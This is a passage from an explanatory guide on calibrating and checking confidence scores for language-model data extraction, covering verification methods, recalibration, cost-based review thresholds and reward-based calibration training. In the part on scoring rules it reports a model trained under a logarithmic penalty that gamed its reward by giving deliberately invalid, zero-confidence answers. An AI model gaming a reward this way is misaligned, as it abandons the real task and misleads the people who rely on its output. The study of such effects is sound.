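An accuracy of 99.1% is possible here for at most 197 fields, or 74% of the test. The figure may describe a smaller group of high-scoring fields, but an analyst shouldn't plan around it. Automatically accepting 800 out of 1,000 fields like these would let through at least 66 errors, not the roughly 7 that 99.1% accuracy implies.

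The same check works for any product that promises high accuracy on a large share of documents. The buyer needs three numbers from the same test: the share of answers accepted, the accuracy of those answers, and the accuracy of all answers before filtering. If a supplier gives only the first two, the promised accuracy may be high because the documents were easy.

### Other ways to check a value against the document

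Goh and Mueller's method, CONSTRUCT, needs no training on checked fields. In five separate calls, it gives a language model the document, the instructions and the completed form, and asks it to look for errors. In some calls the model scores the whole form, in some it scores every field, and in some it lists suspicious fields before scoring the form. A field's final score is the average of its scores from the calls that assess fields.

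For record scores, CONSTRUCT also uses the harmonic mean, which one low score pulls down sharply. Take four fields scored 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25. Their ordinary average is 0.78, but the harmonic mean is

4 / (1/0.95 + 1/0.95 + 1/0.95 + 1/0.25) = 0.56.

In the shopkeeper's claim, the invented object received a field score of 0.25, with the explanation that nothing in the text supported it. GPT-4.1-mini both extracted the fields and checked them. The checking calls could compare the answer with the text, whereas asking a model to check Ferrow's revenue from memory adds no information. The whole record still scored 0.64, so it would have passed a threshold of 0.5.

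Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on outputs from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, across four datasets of texts and tables. For every model and dataset, it was better at ranking wrong records below correct ones than token probability or a single checking call. Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab and report that finance and insurance companies they work with use the method. They aim to detect errors and don't claim that the scores are calibrated.

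*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks whether an extracted value is legible, whether it sits where that field normally appears, and whether it passes rules such as net amount plus tax equals total. To check the position, the method retrieves earlier documents with a similar layout and compares where the field appeared on them. It also has a second, unrelated model extract the same value. Jin, Wang and colleagues work at OCBC, a bank in Singapore that could use such a system itself.

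On real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms, stated confidence and agreement had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.74, while the combined score reached 0.91 to above 0.99. Jin and colleagues also set thresholds meant to keep errors to at most 10% of accepted fields. The full system accepted 49% to 72% of fields, depending on the documents. Thresholds based on stated confidence or agreement accepted between 0.1% and 7%.

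On the real invoices, one extraction model got 51.7% of fields right, so no score could accept more than 57% of its fields (51.7 / 0.9) while keeping 90% of the accepted fields correct. The combined score, without the second model, accepted 39%, which is within that limit.

VERDICT gives each field two scores, one for the value and one for its location on the page. P M and colleagues at Quantiphi use a commercial model to extract the values and a small open model to draw a box around the source of each one. A separate classifier computes the scores from the open model's activations, its token probabilities and an OCR check of the box. The two scores can differ because a value can be correct even when the box is around the wrong part of the page, which would show a reviewer the wrong evidence.

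The table gives each system's ranking of individual values. The figures for Jin and colleagues include the second extraction model.

| System | Evidence beyond the answer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExtractConf (Kumar) | Second reading, OCR, image quality, position | 267 invoice fields | AUROC 0.928 |
| CONSTRUCT (Goh and Mueller) | Five checking calls with the document | Financial texts, personal data, insurance claims, data tables | Better ranking than single-call or one-call-per-field checks |
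| Layout and rules (Jin and colleagues) | OCR, similar past documents, rules, second model | 900 invoices and order forms | AUROC 0.915 to 0.997 |
| VERDICT (P M and colleagues) | Location on the page, model activations, OCR | 15,291 fields from familiar collections; two new kinds of form | AUROC 0.940; 0.61 and 0.78 on the new forms |

The numbers don't show which system is best. Three of the studies use DocILE, but with different fields, extraction models and rules for what counts as a correct answer. All four also test a system that the researchers built themselves.

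Confidence scores can be less reliable on new kinds of document. ExtractConf had an AUROC of 0.858 on receipts after training only on invoices, but VERDICT's value score was not much better than chance on one of its two new forms. P M and colleagues then trained the classifier further on about 120 checked fields from each form. The location score's AUROC rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on the first form and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the second. The value score's AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.799 on the first form but fell from 0.841 to 0.745 on the second. An analyst with invoices from a new country or in a new format should check a fresh sample before relying on the old scores.

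A system that is almost always wrong can also have a high AUROC. Before P M and colleagues trained their open model to locate values, it found the right place for 2% of fields on one form. The location score on that form had an AUROC of 0.980 and an expected calibration error of 0.006, because nearly every location was wrong and nearly every score was low. A threshold of 0.5 accepted 1% of the fields.

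### Values the model has to calculate

Some fields need a calculation. If Ostrand's annual report lists revenue of $7.9 million this year and $7.3 million last year, revenue grew by 8.2%, but "8.2%" may not appear in the report. Checking the answer with a text search would then wrongly mark it as invented.

FAITH measures how well models handle such figures. Zhang and colleagues hid numbers in the annual reports of large US companies and asked models to restore them from the report's tables and nearby text. Some numbers could be read from a single cell, while others required comparing one item across years, combining two items, or a longer calculation. In a hand-labelled sample of 300 numbers that could be restored, 212 needed only one cell.

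On FAITH, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well overall but got 10% to 20% of the multi-step calculations wrong, and smaller open models got almost none of the hardest ones right. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. FAITH has no confidence scores, but its results are a reason to calibrate looked-up and calculated fields separately.

Repeating a calculation doesn't reliably expose an error. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters questions about company filings, then sampled eight more answers to each question. On FinQA, a set of questions written by financial analysts, all eight agreed with the original answer for 36% to 82% of questions, depending on the model. Between 15% and 23% of these unanimous answers were wrong.

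Among the wrong unanimous answers, 38% to 53% used the right inputs but calculated the result incorrectly. Another 27% to 38% lacked at least one needed input, for example because the model used the wrong year or line of the table. In both cases the model had been given the filing and repeated its mistake.

Wang also trained probes on the models' activations. On unanimous FinQA answers, the probes' AUROC was 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the better of token probability and P(True). A reviewer who could check only 20% of all Qwen3-8B's answers would find 45% of its errors by using the probe to choose which to check, and 37% by using P(True).

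The advantage is real but limited. In a smaller test, a probe on an untrained network, which can pick up only superficial features of the text, reached an AUROC of about 0.63. TAT-QA, a second set of financial questions, had too few unanimous errors to establish an advantage for all three models. AUROC also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when probes trained on one set were tested on the other.

### Real numbers in the wrong field

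Page evidence works well against the invented VAT number, which isn't on the page, but much less well when the model copies a real number into the wrong field. In the test by Jin and colleagues, software found 85.4% of one model's values on the real invoices, but only 51.7% were correct. Even if the values found included every correct one, at least 39% of them were wrong for their field. Some were nearly right, such as a company name with an extra word, but were marked wrong because the grading required the whole name to match.

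In one example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the issue date of a broadcast confirmation as 6 August 2020, with an average stated confidence of 0.995 over five answers. The correct date was 21 July, and the model had given the date in the footer, which recorded when someone printed the page. The footer date was sharp and easy to read, so OCR and image quality did not reveal the error. The combined score was only 0.083, because issue dates rarely appear in the footer.

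Position is less helpful when similar fields are close together. Suppose Ostrand's invoice lists a net amount of €1,600, VAT of €320 and a total of €1,920, one below the other. If the model enters €1,600 as the total, the number is legible and in roughly the right place. A rule that net plus VAT must equal the total would catch the error, but only if the form has all three fields. P M and colleagues found that the AUROC of their value score was 0.05 to 0.13 lower for fields with a similar neighbour, such as a second date or name, than for fields without one.

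A second model can help because it may not make the same mistake. But a prominent, irrelevant date can also mislead both models, so that they give the same wrong answer.

A correctly extracted field can still be false, because the document itself may be wrong or out of date. If Ostrand typed the wrong total, a perfect extraction will copy it, and checking the sample against the invoice would not catch the error. Catching it requires an independent source, such as the supplier or a company register.

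### Correct fields and correct records

An invoice record is usually useful only if all the fields someone relies on are correct. If each of five fields has a 90% chance of being right, and errors in one field are independent of errors in the others, the chance that the whole record is right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59.

Even with 90% of the fields correct, about 410 of 1,000 such records would contain at least one error. For 90% of the records to be fully correct, each field would need to be about 98% accurate.

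Errors are often not independent, because a blurred scan can spoil several fields at once. At one extreme, all 500 errors fall in the same 100 invoices, and the other 900 are fully correct. At the other extreme, the errors fall in 500 different invoices, and only 500 are fully correct. The same field accuracy is therefore compatible with anywhere from 50% to 90% of invoices being fully correct.

In an intermediate case, 50 of the 1,000 scans are unreadable and every field in them is wrong. The other 950 invoices then need a field accuracy of 94.7% to bring the average to 90%. If errors in those invoices are independent, about 725 of them are fully correct.

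Goh and Mueller measured both kinds of accuracy. The table compares GPT-5's results with the share of correct records we would expect if errors were independent and all fields were equally difficult.

| Dataset | Fields per record | Field accuracy | Expected correct records | Actual correct records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial texts | 7 | 94.9% | 69% | 70% |
| Personal data | 56 | 97.9% | 30% | 46% |
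| Insurance claims | 4 | 76.7% | 35% | 30% |
| Data tables | 7 | 95.6% | 73% | 76% |

Errors clustered most clearly in the personal data. Most of its 56 fields are empty for any given text, and leaving such a field empty counts as correct. This helps explain how a model can get almost 98% of fields right and still make a mistake in more than half of the records.

The insurance claims had fewer correct records than expected. This may be due to chance or to differences in accuracy between fields. If one field is always right and another is right 60% of the time, their average accuracy is 80%. Squaring that average gives an expected 64% of records with both fields right, but the true figure is 60%.

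If five fields on an invoice each have a calibrated score of 0.9, multiplying them gives a score of 0.59 for the whole record, which is too low if errors cluster in the same invoices. Taking the lowest score gives 0.9, which is too high unless all the errors coincide. An analyst can measure record accuracy directly by checking every field in a sample of invoices and counting the records that are fully correct. Only the fields that someone will use need to count. If a payment depends on just the supplier, invoice number and total, the multiplied score rises to 0.73, and an invented VAT number doesn't make the record wrong for that purpose.

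## Correcting the scores and deciding what to check by hand

In the checked sample, rows with a score of 0.95 were correct 70% of the time, so the analyst can replace 0.95 with 0.70 throughout the table. Similarly, 0.85 becomes 0.60, and an original 0.60 becomes 0.40. Statisticians call this recalibration. Once the rows have been checked, the analyst can do it in a few minutes without access to the model.

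### Fitting a correction

Reading the accuracy off a table works when there are only three scores. With 50 different scores, most would have only a few checked rows each, so the analyst needs a method that also uses the rows with neighbouring scores.

Isotonic regression finds the corrected scores with the smallest squared error on the checked rows, while never giving a higher raw score a lower corrected one. In the sample, accuracy already rises with the score, so the method returns the observed accuracies of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70. If 40 of the 50 rows scored 0.85 had been correct, their accuracy would have been 80%, higher than the 70% for rows scored 0.95. Isotonic regression would then have merged the two groups and given both a corrected score of 124/170, or 0.73.

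Logistic scaling, or Platt scaling after the computer scientist John Platt, fits a smooth curve instead:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

Software fits a and b to make the observed pattern of correct and wrong rows as probable as possible. For the sample, it finds a = 3.603 and b = −2.596, and these values turn the three scores into 0.70, 0.61 and 0.39. The curve also corrects scores that don't appear in the sample, so a row scored 0.90 would get 0.66.

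Logistic scaling has only two numbers to fit, so it can work with a hundred or so checked rows, but it can't fit a pattern that doesn't match its curve. Isotonic regression can fit any rising pattern, but with few rows it also fits chance differences between them.

On the 200 rows used for the fit, the corrected scores have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, so on average they match the share of figures that are correct. Their Brier score is 0.222. The AUROC stays at 0.606 because the correction didn't change the order of the scores, so they separate correct figures from wrong ones no better than before.

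Correcting scores separately for each type of company can improve the ranking. If 0.95 becomes 0.70 for listed companies and 0.30 for private ones, rows that were tied now have different scores. The improvement comes from the company type, which the raw score did not reflect.

A correction also applies only to the prompt it was fitted on. Meyer and colleagues found that rewording the prompt can change the scores, so an analyst who rewords it should check new rows and fit the correction again.

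### Testing the correction on other rows

The ECE of zero is not evidence that the correction works, because the analyst chose the corrected scores to match those same rows. For example, if all 200 rows had different raw scores and the analyst replaced each score with the accuracy of its one-row group, every correct row would get 1 and every wrong row 0. The ECE and the Brier score would both be zero, but the correction would be useless for any other row.

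So one sample has to fit the correction and another has to test it. Suppose the analyst checks a second random sample of 200 rows:

| Corrected score | Rows | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 120 | 80 | 67% |
| 0.60 | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 0.40 | 30 | 10 | 33% |

The ECE is now 0.60 × 0.033 + 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.067 = 0.04, about what chance alone would produce with groups of this size. The correction also lowered the Brier score on the same rows, from 0.294 for the raw scores to 0.226.

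An analyst who can check only 200 rows in total can use cross-validation. The analyst divides the rows at random into five parts of 40, fits the correction on four parts, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Each row then has a corrected score from a fit that didn't include it. The analyst can fit the correction for the rest of the table on all 200 rows.

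### When a check is worth its cost

A corrected score allows the analyst to compare the cost of checking a row with the cost of leaving it alone. If a row has a corrected score of p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p. Accepting it unchecked therefore costs (1 − p) times the cost of an error on average, while checking it costs the price of a check. The analyst should accept the row if

(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of a check,

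which is the same as

p > 1 − cost of a check / cost of an error.

Suppose a check costs $2 in staff time and a wrong revenue figure costs $50, for instance because a salesperson prepares an offer for a company that is far too small. A row can then go unchecked only if its corrected score exceeds 1 − 2/50 = 0.96. The highest corrected score is 0.70, so the analyst should check every row. If an error costs only $6, the threshold falls to 0.67. The rows at 0.70 can then go unchecked, with an average error cost of $1.80 each. Those at 0.60 and 0.40 would cost $2.40 and $3.60, more than the $2 check, so the analyst should still check them.

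To see what the rule saves, suppose that all 1,000 figures in the table come from the model's memory and have the same mix of scores as the first sample. Then 600 rows have a corrected score of 0.70 and contain 180 errors, and the other 400 rows contain 190 errors. The last column of the table assumes that another signal could identify the recalled values among the 600 rows. At the rates in the earlier example, 400 of those 600 rows would be recalled values, and ten of them would be wrong.

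| Cost of an error | Check every row | Accept every row | Accept the 600 rows at 0.70 | Accept only the 400 recalled values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $2,000 | $18,500 | $9,800 | $1,700 |
| $6 | $2,000 | $2,220 | $1,880 | $1,260 |

If each error costs $6, the corrected scores save $120, or 6% of the cost of checking everything. A score that separated recalled from invented values would save $740. With that score, the analyst could save money by leaving recalled values unchecked even if each error cost $50, because those values are right 97.5% of the time. The analyst can use recalibrated scores to choose which rule to follow, but most of the possible saving depends on discrimination.

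The raw scores would have led to worse decisions. If an error costs $30, the threshold is 0.93 and a raw score of 0.95 passes. The analyst would accept 600 rows, believing that errors would cost an average of $1.50 per row when they would actually cost $9.

With 84 of 120 rows correct, the top group's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 78%. In the second sample it was 67%, which is the break-even point when an error costs $6. Near that point, a wrong decision about whether to check costs little. If the true accuracy were 62%, accepting a row would cost $2.28 on average, compared with $2 for checking it.

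The rule assumes that a check always finds and fixes an error. If checks catch only 90% of errors, the benefit of checking shrinks by a tenth, and the threshold for a $50 error falls from 0.96 to 0.956. Costs also differ between rows, because a wrong revenue figure for a major customer does more damage than one for a company nobody will contact. When time rather than money is short, the analyst can sort the rows by (1 − p) × cost of an error and check those with the highest values first. A row at 0.70 with a possible loss of $100 then comes before a row at 0.40 with a possible loss of $6.

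### Stating the threshold in the question

The model could apply the same rule itself by leaving a field empty when its figure is too doubtful. Kalai and colleagues propose a grading scheme for benchmarks that would encourage this. Each question tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect

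p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75 the formula gives 3 points, but the September 2025 text of the paper gives 2, which seems to be a slip. With a penalty of 2, answering would gain points on average whenever the probability of being correct is above 0.67, so a model that followed the stated threshold of 0.75 would give up points by not answering between 0.67 and 0.75.

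The analyst's costs can be converted into this scheme. An empty field leads to a $2 check. Compared with leaving the field empty, a correct figure saves $2, and a wrong figure that nobody checks costs an extra $4 if an error costs $6. If $2 counts as one point, the gain is 1 and the penalty is 2, so t is 0.67, the same threshold as before. If an error costs $50, the penalty is 24 points and t is 0.96.

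Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose scoring language models in a similar way, with two additions. Each question should state the confidence threshold for answering, because a model can't choose the right amount of caution if it doesn't know the penalty. The scheme should also apply to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since adding a separate hallucination test would leave those benchmarks still rewarding guesses.

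They call this adjustment of answers to the stated threshold "behavioural calibration". It can be tested without confidence scores. An analyst can request the same 200 revenues with thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and compare the results. If the model leaves as many fields empty at 0.5 as at 0.9, the instruction has no useful effect.

This can happen even after training. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on maths problems. They drew a random threshold for each problem, stated it in the prompt with the wording Kalai and colleagues suggest, and rewarded the model accordingly. In these preliminary experiments, the model declined to answer more and more problems as training went on, but the stated threshold made little difference. It declined too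 many even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

### Rewarding an accurate score

Wu and colleagues then removed the threshold from the prompt and had the model write a confidence score p with each answer. An answer counts at every threshold up to p, and above p it counts as "I don't know". They also rescaled the points so that a correct answer always earns 1, a wrong one −1, and declining 2t − 1. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is

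1 − (1 − p)² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one.

This is one point for a correct answer minus the squared error of the score, the quantity that the Brier score averages.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already used this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They started from the usual training reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtracted the squared error of the confidence score. A guess with a score of 0.95 earns 0.9975 if it is right and −0.9025 if it is wrong. If an invented revenue figure has a 15% chance of being right, giving it a score of 0.95 earns −0.62 on average, while a score of 0.15, which matches that chance, earns 0.02.

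Damani and colleagues prove that, under a penalty like this, a model gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and scoring it honestly. An answer with probability p of being right gets p on average for correctness and, with an honest score of p, loses p(1 − p) on average in squared error. The result is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with a score of 0 avoids any squared error, but its reward is also 0.

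The proof does not apply to every proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 30% chance of being right earns −0.31 on average even with an honest confidence score, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence score of 0 earns 0. Damani and colleagues saw the effect of this in a small guessing game with five options. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer with a confidence score of 0 nearly every time, and its accuracy was zero. The model trained with the squared penalty had an accuracy of 34.4%. However, a model they trained with the logarithmic penalty on real questions did not do this.

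Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets | AUROC on other sets |
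|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a separate classifier for the score | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with the new reward barely reduced accuracy, and it improved both the calibration and the ranking, which recalibration can't improve. On unfamiliar questions the scores were still off by 21 percentage points on average, less than half the error after ordinary training. When Damani and colleagues trained on maths instead, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 on maths problems and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects.

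A revenue table would be unlike the training data of a model trained on HotpotQA or maths. An analyst using that model would still need to check a sample and correct the scores, but the better ranking would make the corrected scores more useful.

Damani and colleagues' prompt had the model analyse its own uncertainty before it wrote a score, so they also tested whether the improvement came from this analysis or from the reward. When they asked the model trained only on correctness for the same analysis, its ECE on the other sets fell from 0.46 to 0.39. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.21 with the analysis and 0.26 without it. Asking an ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before it scores a revenue figure may help a little, but much less than training.

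Damani and colleagues also tested for the problem of Ferrow's two revenues, $48.2 million and $61 million, which each had a score of 0.95. They asked each question several times and added up the scores of the different answers. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 1, as they should be. On unfamiliar questions they were often above 1, though less so than after ordinary training. The researchers acknowledge that their models can still give high scores to contradictory answers.

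### How far the skill carries over

Wu and colleagues tested their maths-trained model on SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts, without further training. This test is closer to the revenue table because the model has to answer from memory. The other test below, BeyondAIME, consists of 100 very hard maths problems. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE.

| Test | Measure | Before training | After training |
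|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | Accuracy | 29.1% | 39.5% |
| BeyondAIME | Calibration error | 0.632 | 0.177 |
| BeyondAIME | AUROC | 0.715 | 0.902 |
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| SimpleQA | Calibration error | 0.821 | 0.459 |
| SimpleQA | AUROC | 0.561 | 0.704 |

The model learned no new facts, but its scores ranked its answers better on a subject it had not trained on. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge. The improved ranking supports this conclusion more than the calibration does. The model's calibration error was 0.459. If its scores were too high throughout, they averaged about 0.5, although only 6% of its answers were right. Wu and colleagues describe this error as on par with those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Grok-4's was 0.307, and GPT-5's was 0.098.

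They also tried a confidence score that the model doesn't write out. During this kind of training, a second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward, and its prediction can serve as the score. On BeyondAIME, which covers the subject used in training, the critic had a calibration error of only 0.061, the best of all the methods. That good calibration didn't carry over to SimpleQA, where its error was 0.665, well above that of the written scores.

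For longer texts, such as a company profile, one score per answer is too coarse. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train models to write a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. During training, another model compares each sentence with reference documents and rates how factual it is. The closer the score is to that rating, the higher the reward. A false sentence with a low score is not penalized, because the aim is to flag false statements, not prevent them. The reward is logarithmic, so the researchers add further rewards for informative text and correct format.

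They report that, on three sets of questions with long answers, the method is better calibrated than methods that compare repeated answers and runs 20 times as fast. The models were Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both from 2024. The method also depends on reference documents, so for a private company that publishes nothing, the checking model would have no evidence to compare with the revenue.

### Scores that the model never tries

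Training by reward can only reinforce what a model already sometimes does. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that, before training, three open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers to maths problems a confidence score below 0.5, and most of their wrong answers had high scores. If a model writes 0.15 once in a thousand answers, training can rarely reward it for doing so. The paper also proves that the adjustment to each score is proportional to how often the model writes it.

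This explains the earlier finding that Qwen3-8B's calibration error fell during training with Damani and colleagues' reward while its AUROC did not improve. The researchers also saw the effect when they compared an easier and a harder set of maths problems. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole range of scores before training by reward begins. For each problem, they collect 50 answers from the model and give each answer a target score halfway between the model's success rate on that problem and the answer's own result, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, its correct answers get a target of 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.1. The average target still equals the success rate, since 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. The model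 then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target. It learns the scores from all the examples but the reasoning only from correct answers, so it doesn't learn to repeat its mistakes.

This preparation lowered the ECE after training with Damani and colleagues' reward from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight other sets, several of which test factual recall. The AUROC on the other sets rose only from 0.694 to 0.713. CalibSFT without the later reward training also improved the ECE on those sets, from 0.469 to 0.255, but lowered the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. Outside the training subject, then, the scores mostly moved closer to the average accuracy and became only slightly better at identifying wrong answers.

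### Consistency in place of truth

A model trained to predict its own accuracy may learn to predict something that correlates with accuracy instead. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to choose the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04. After training it was 0.73, but the confidence scores then came from a probe instead of the models' written text.

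They then compared the trained scores with both accuracy and consistency. Consistency here means how strongly the model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. For example, if a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the other three, including the right one, 0.01 each, its accuracy on the question is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

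On new medical topics, the scores of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Many questions that the model reliably got wrong received high scores, and no score was below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the scores tracked accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their scores tracked consistency instead. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the scores followed consistency more closely the less a question resembled the training data.

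Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn both a record of how well they do on familiar kinds of question, which is of little use elsewhere, and a way to gauge how settled their own answer is, which works on any subject. But a model has no direct access to the truth, and its false answers can be as settled as its true ones. Such errors may be impossible to detect from the model alone.

If so, training would lower the score of a revenue figure that changes from run to run, but not the score of an invented $48.2 million that the model repeats every time. Such repeated errors made up about a third of all errors in the small test by Meyer and colleagues.

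This evidence is limited because the models were small, answered without reasoning, and chose from a list of options. They also predicted their accuracy before answering, whereas Damani and colleagues' models solve the problem first and then examine their solution, which might reveal a mistake. Consistency is still a reasonable guide, since a competent model is usually right when it keeps giving the same answer.

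The results of Damani and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues don't show whether the scores measure more than consistency, however. A score could reach an AUROC of 0.68 or 0.70 on unfamiliar questions just by ranking answers the model gives consistently above those it doesn't. To rule this out, researchers would have to take a model trained with one of these rewards, ask it each unfamiliar question 20 times, and keep only the questions on which all 20 answers agree. Consistency would then be the same for every question and couldn't raise the AUROC. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 on these questions would show that the score measures more than consistency. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the AUROC's margin of error would be about 0.08.

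The closest evidence comes from Wang's probes for questions about company filings, which ranked even unanimous answers better than chance but did worse on a different set of questions. Those models were also given the filing, unlike a model that answers from memory.

An analyst who skips high-scoring rows should therefore still check a random sample of them. Scores are worse at revealing errors that the model repeats every time, but a random sample is as likely to include those errors as any others.
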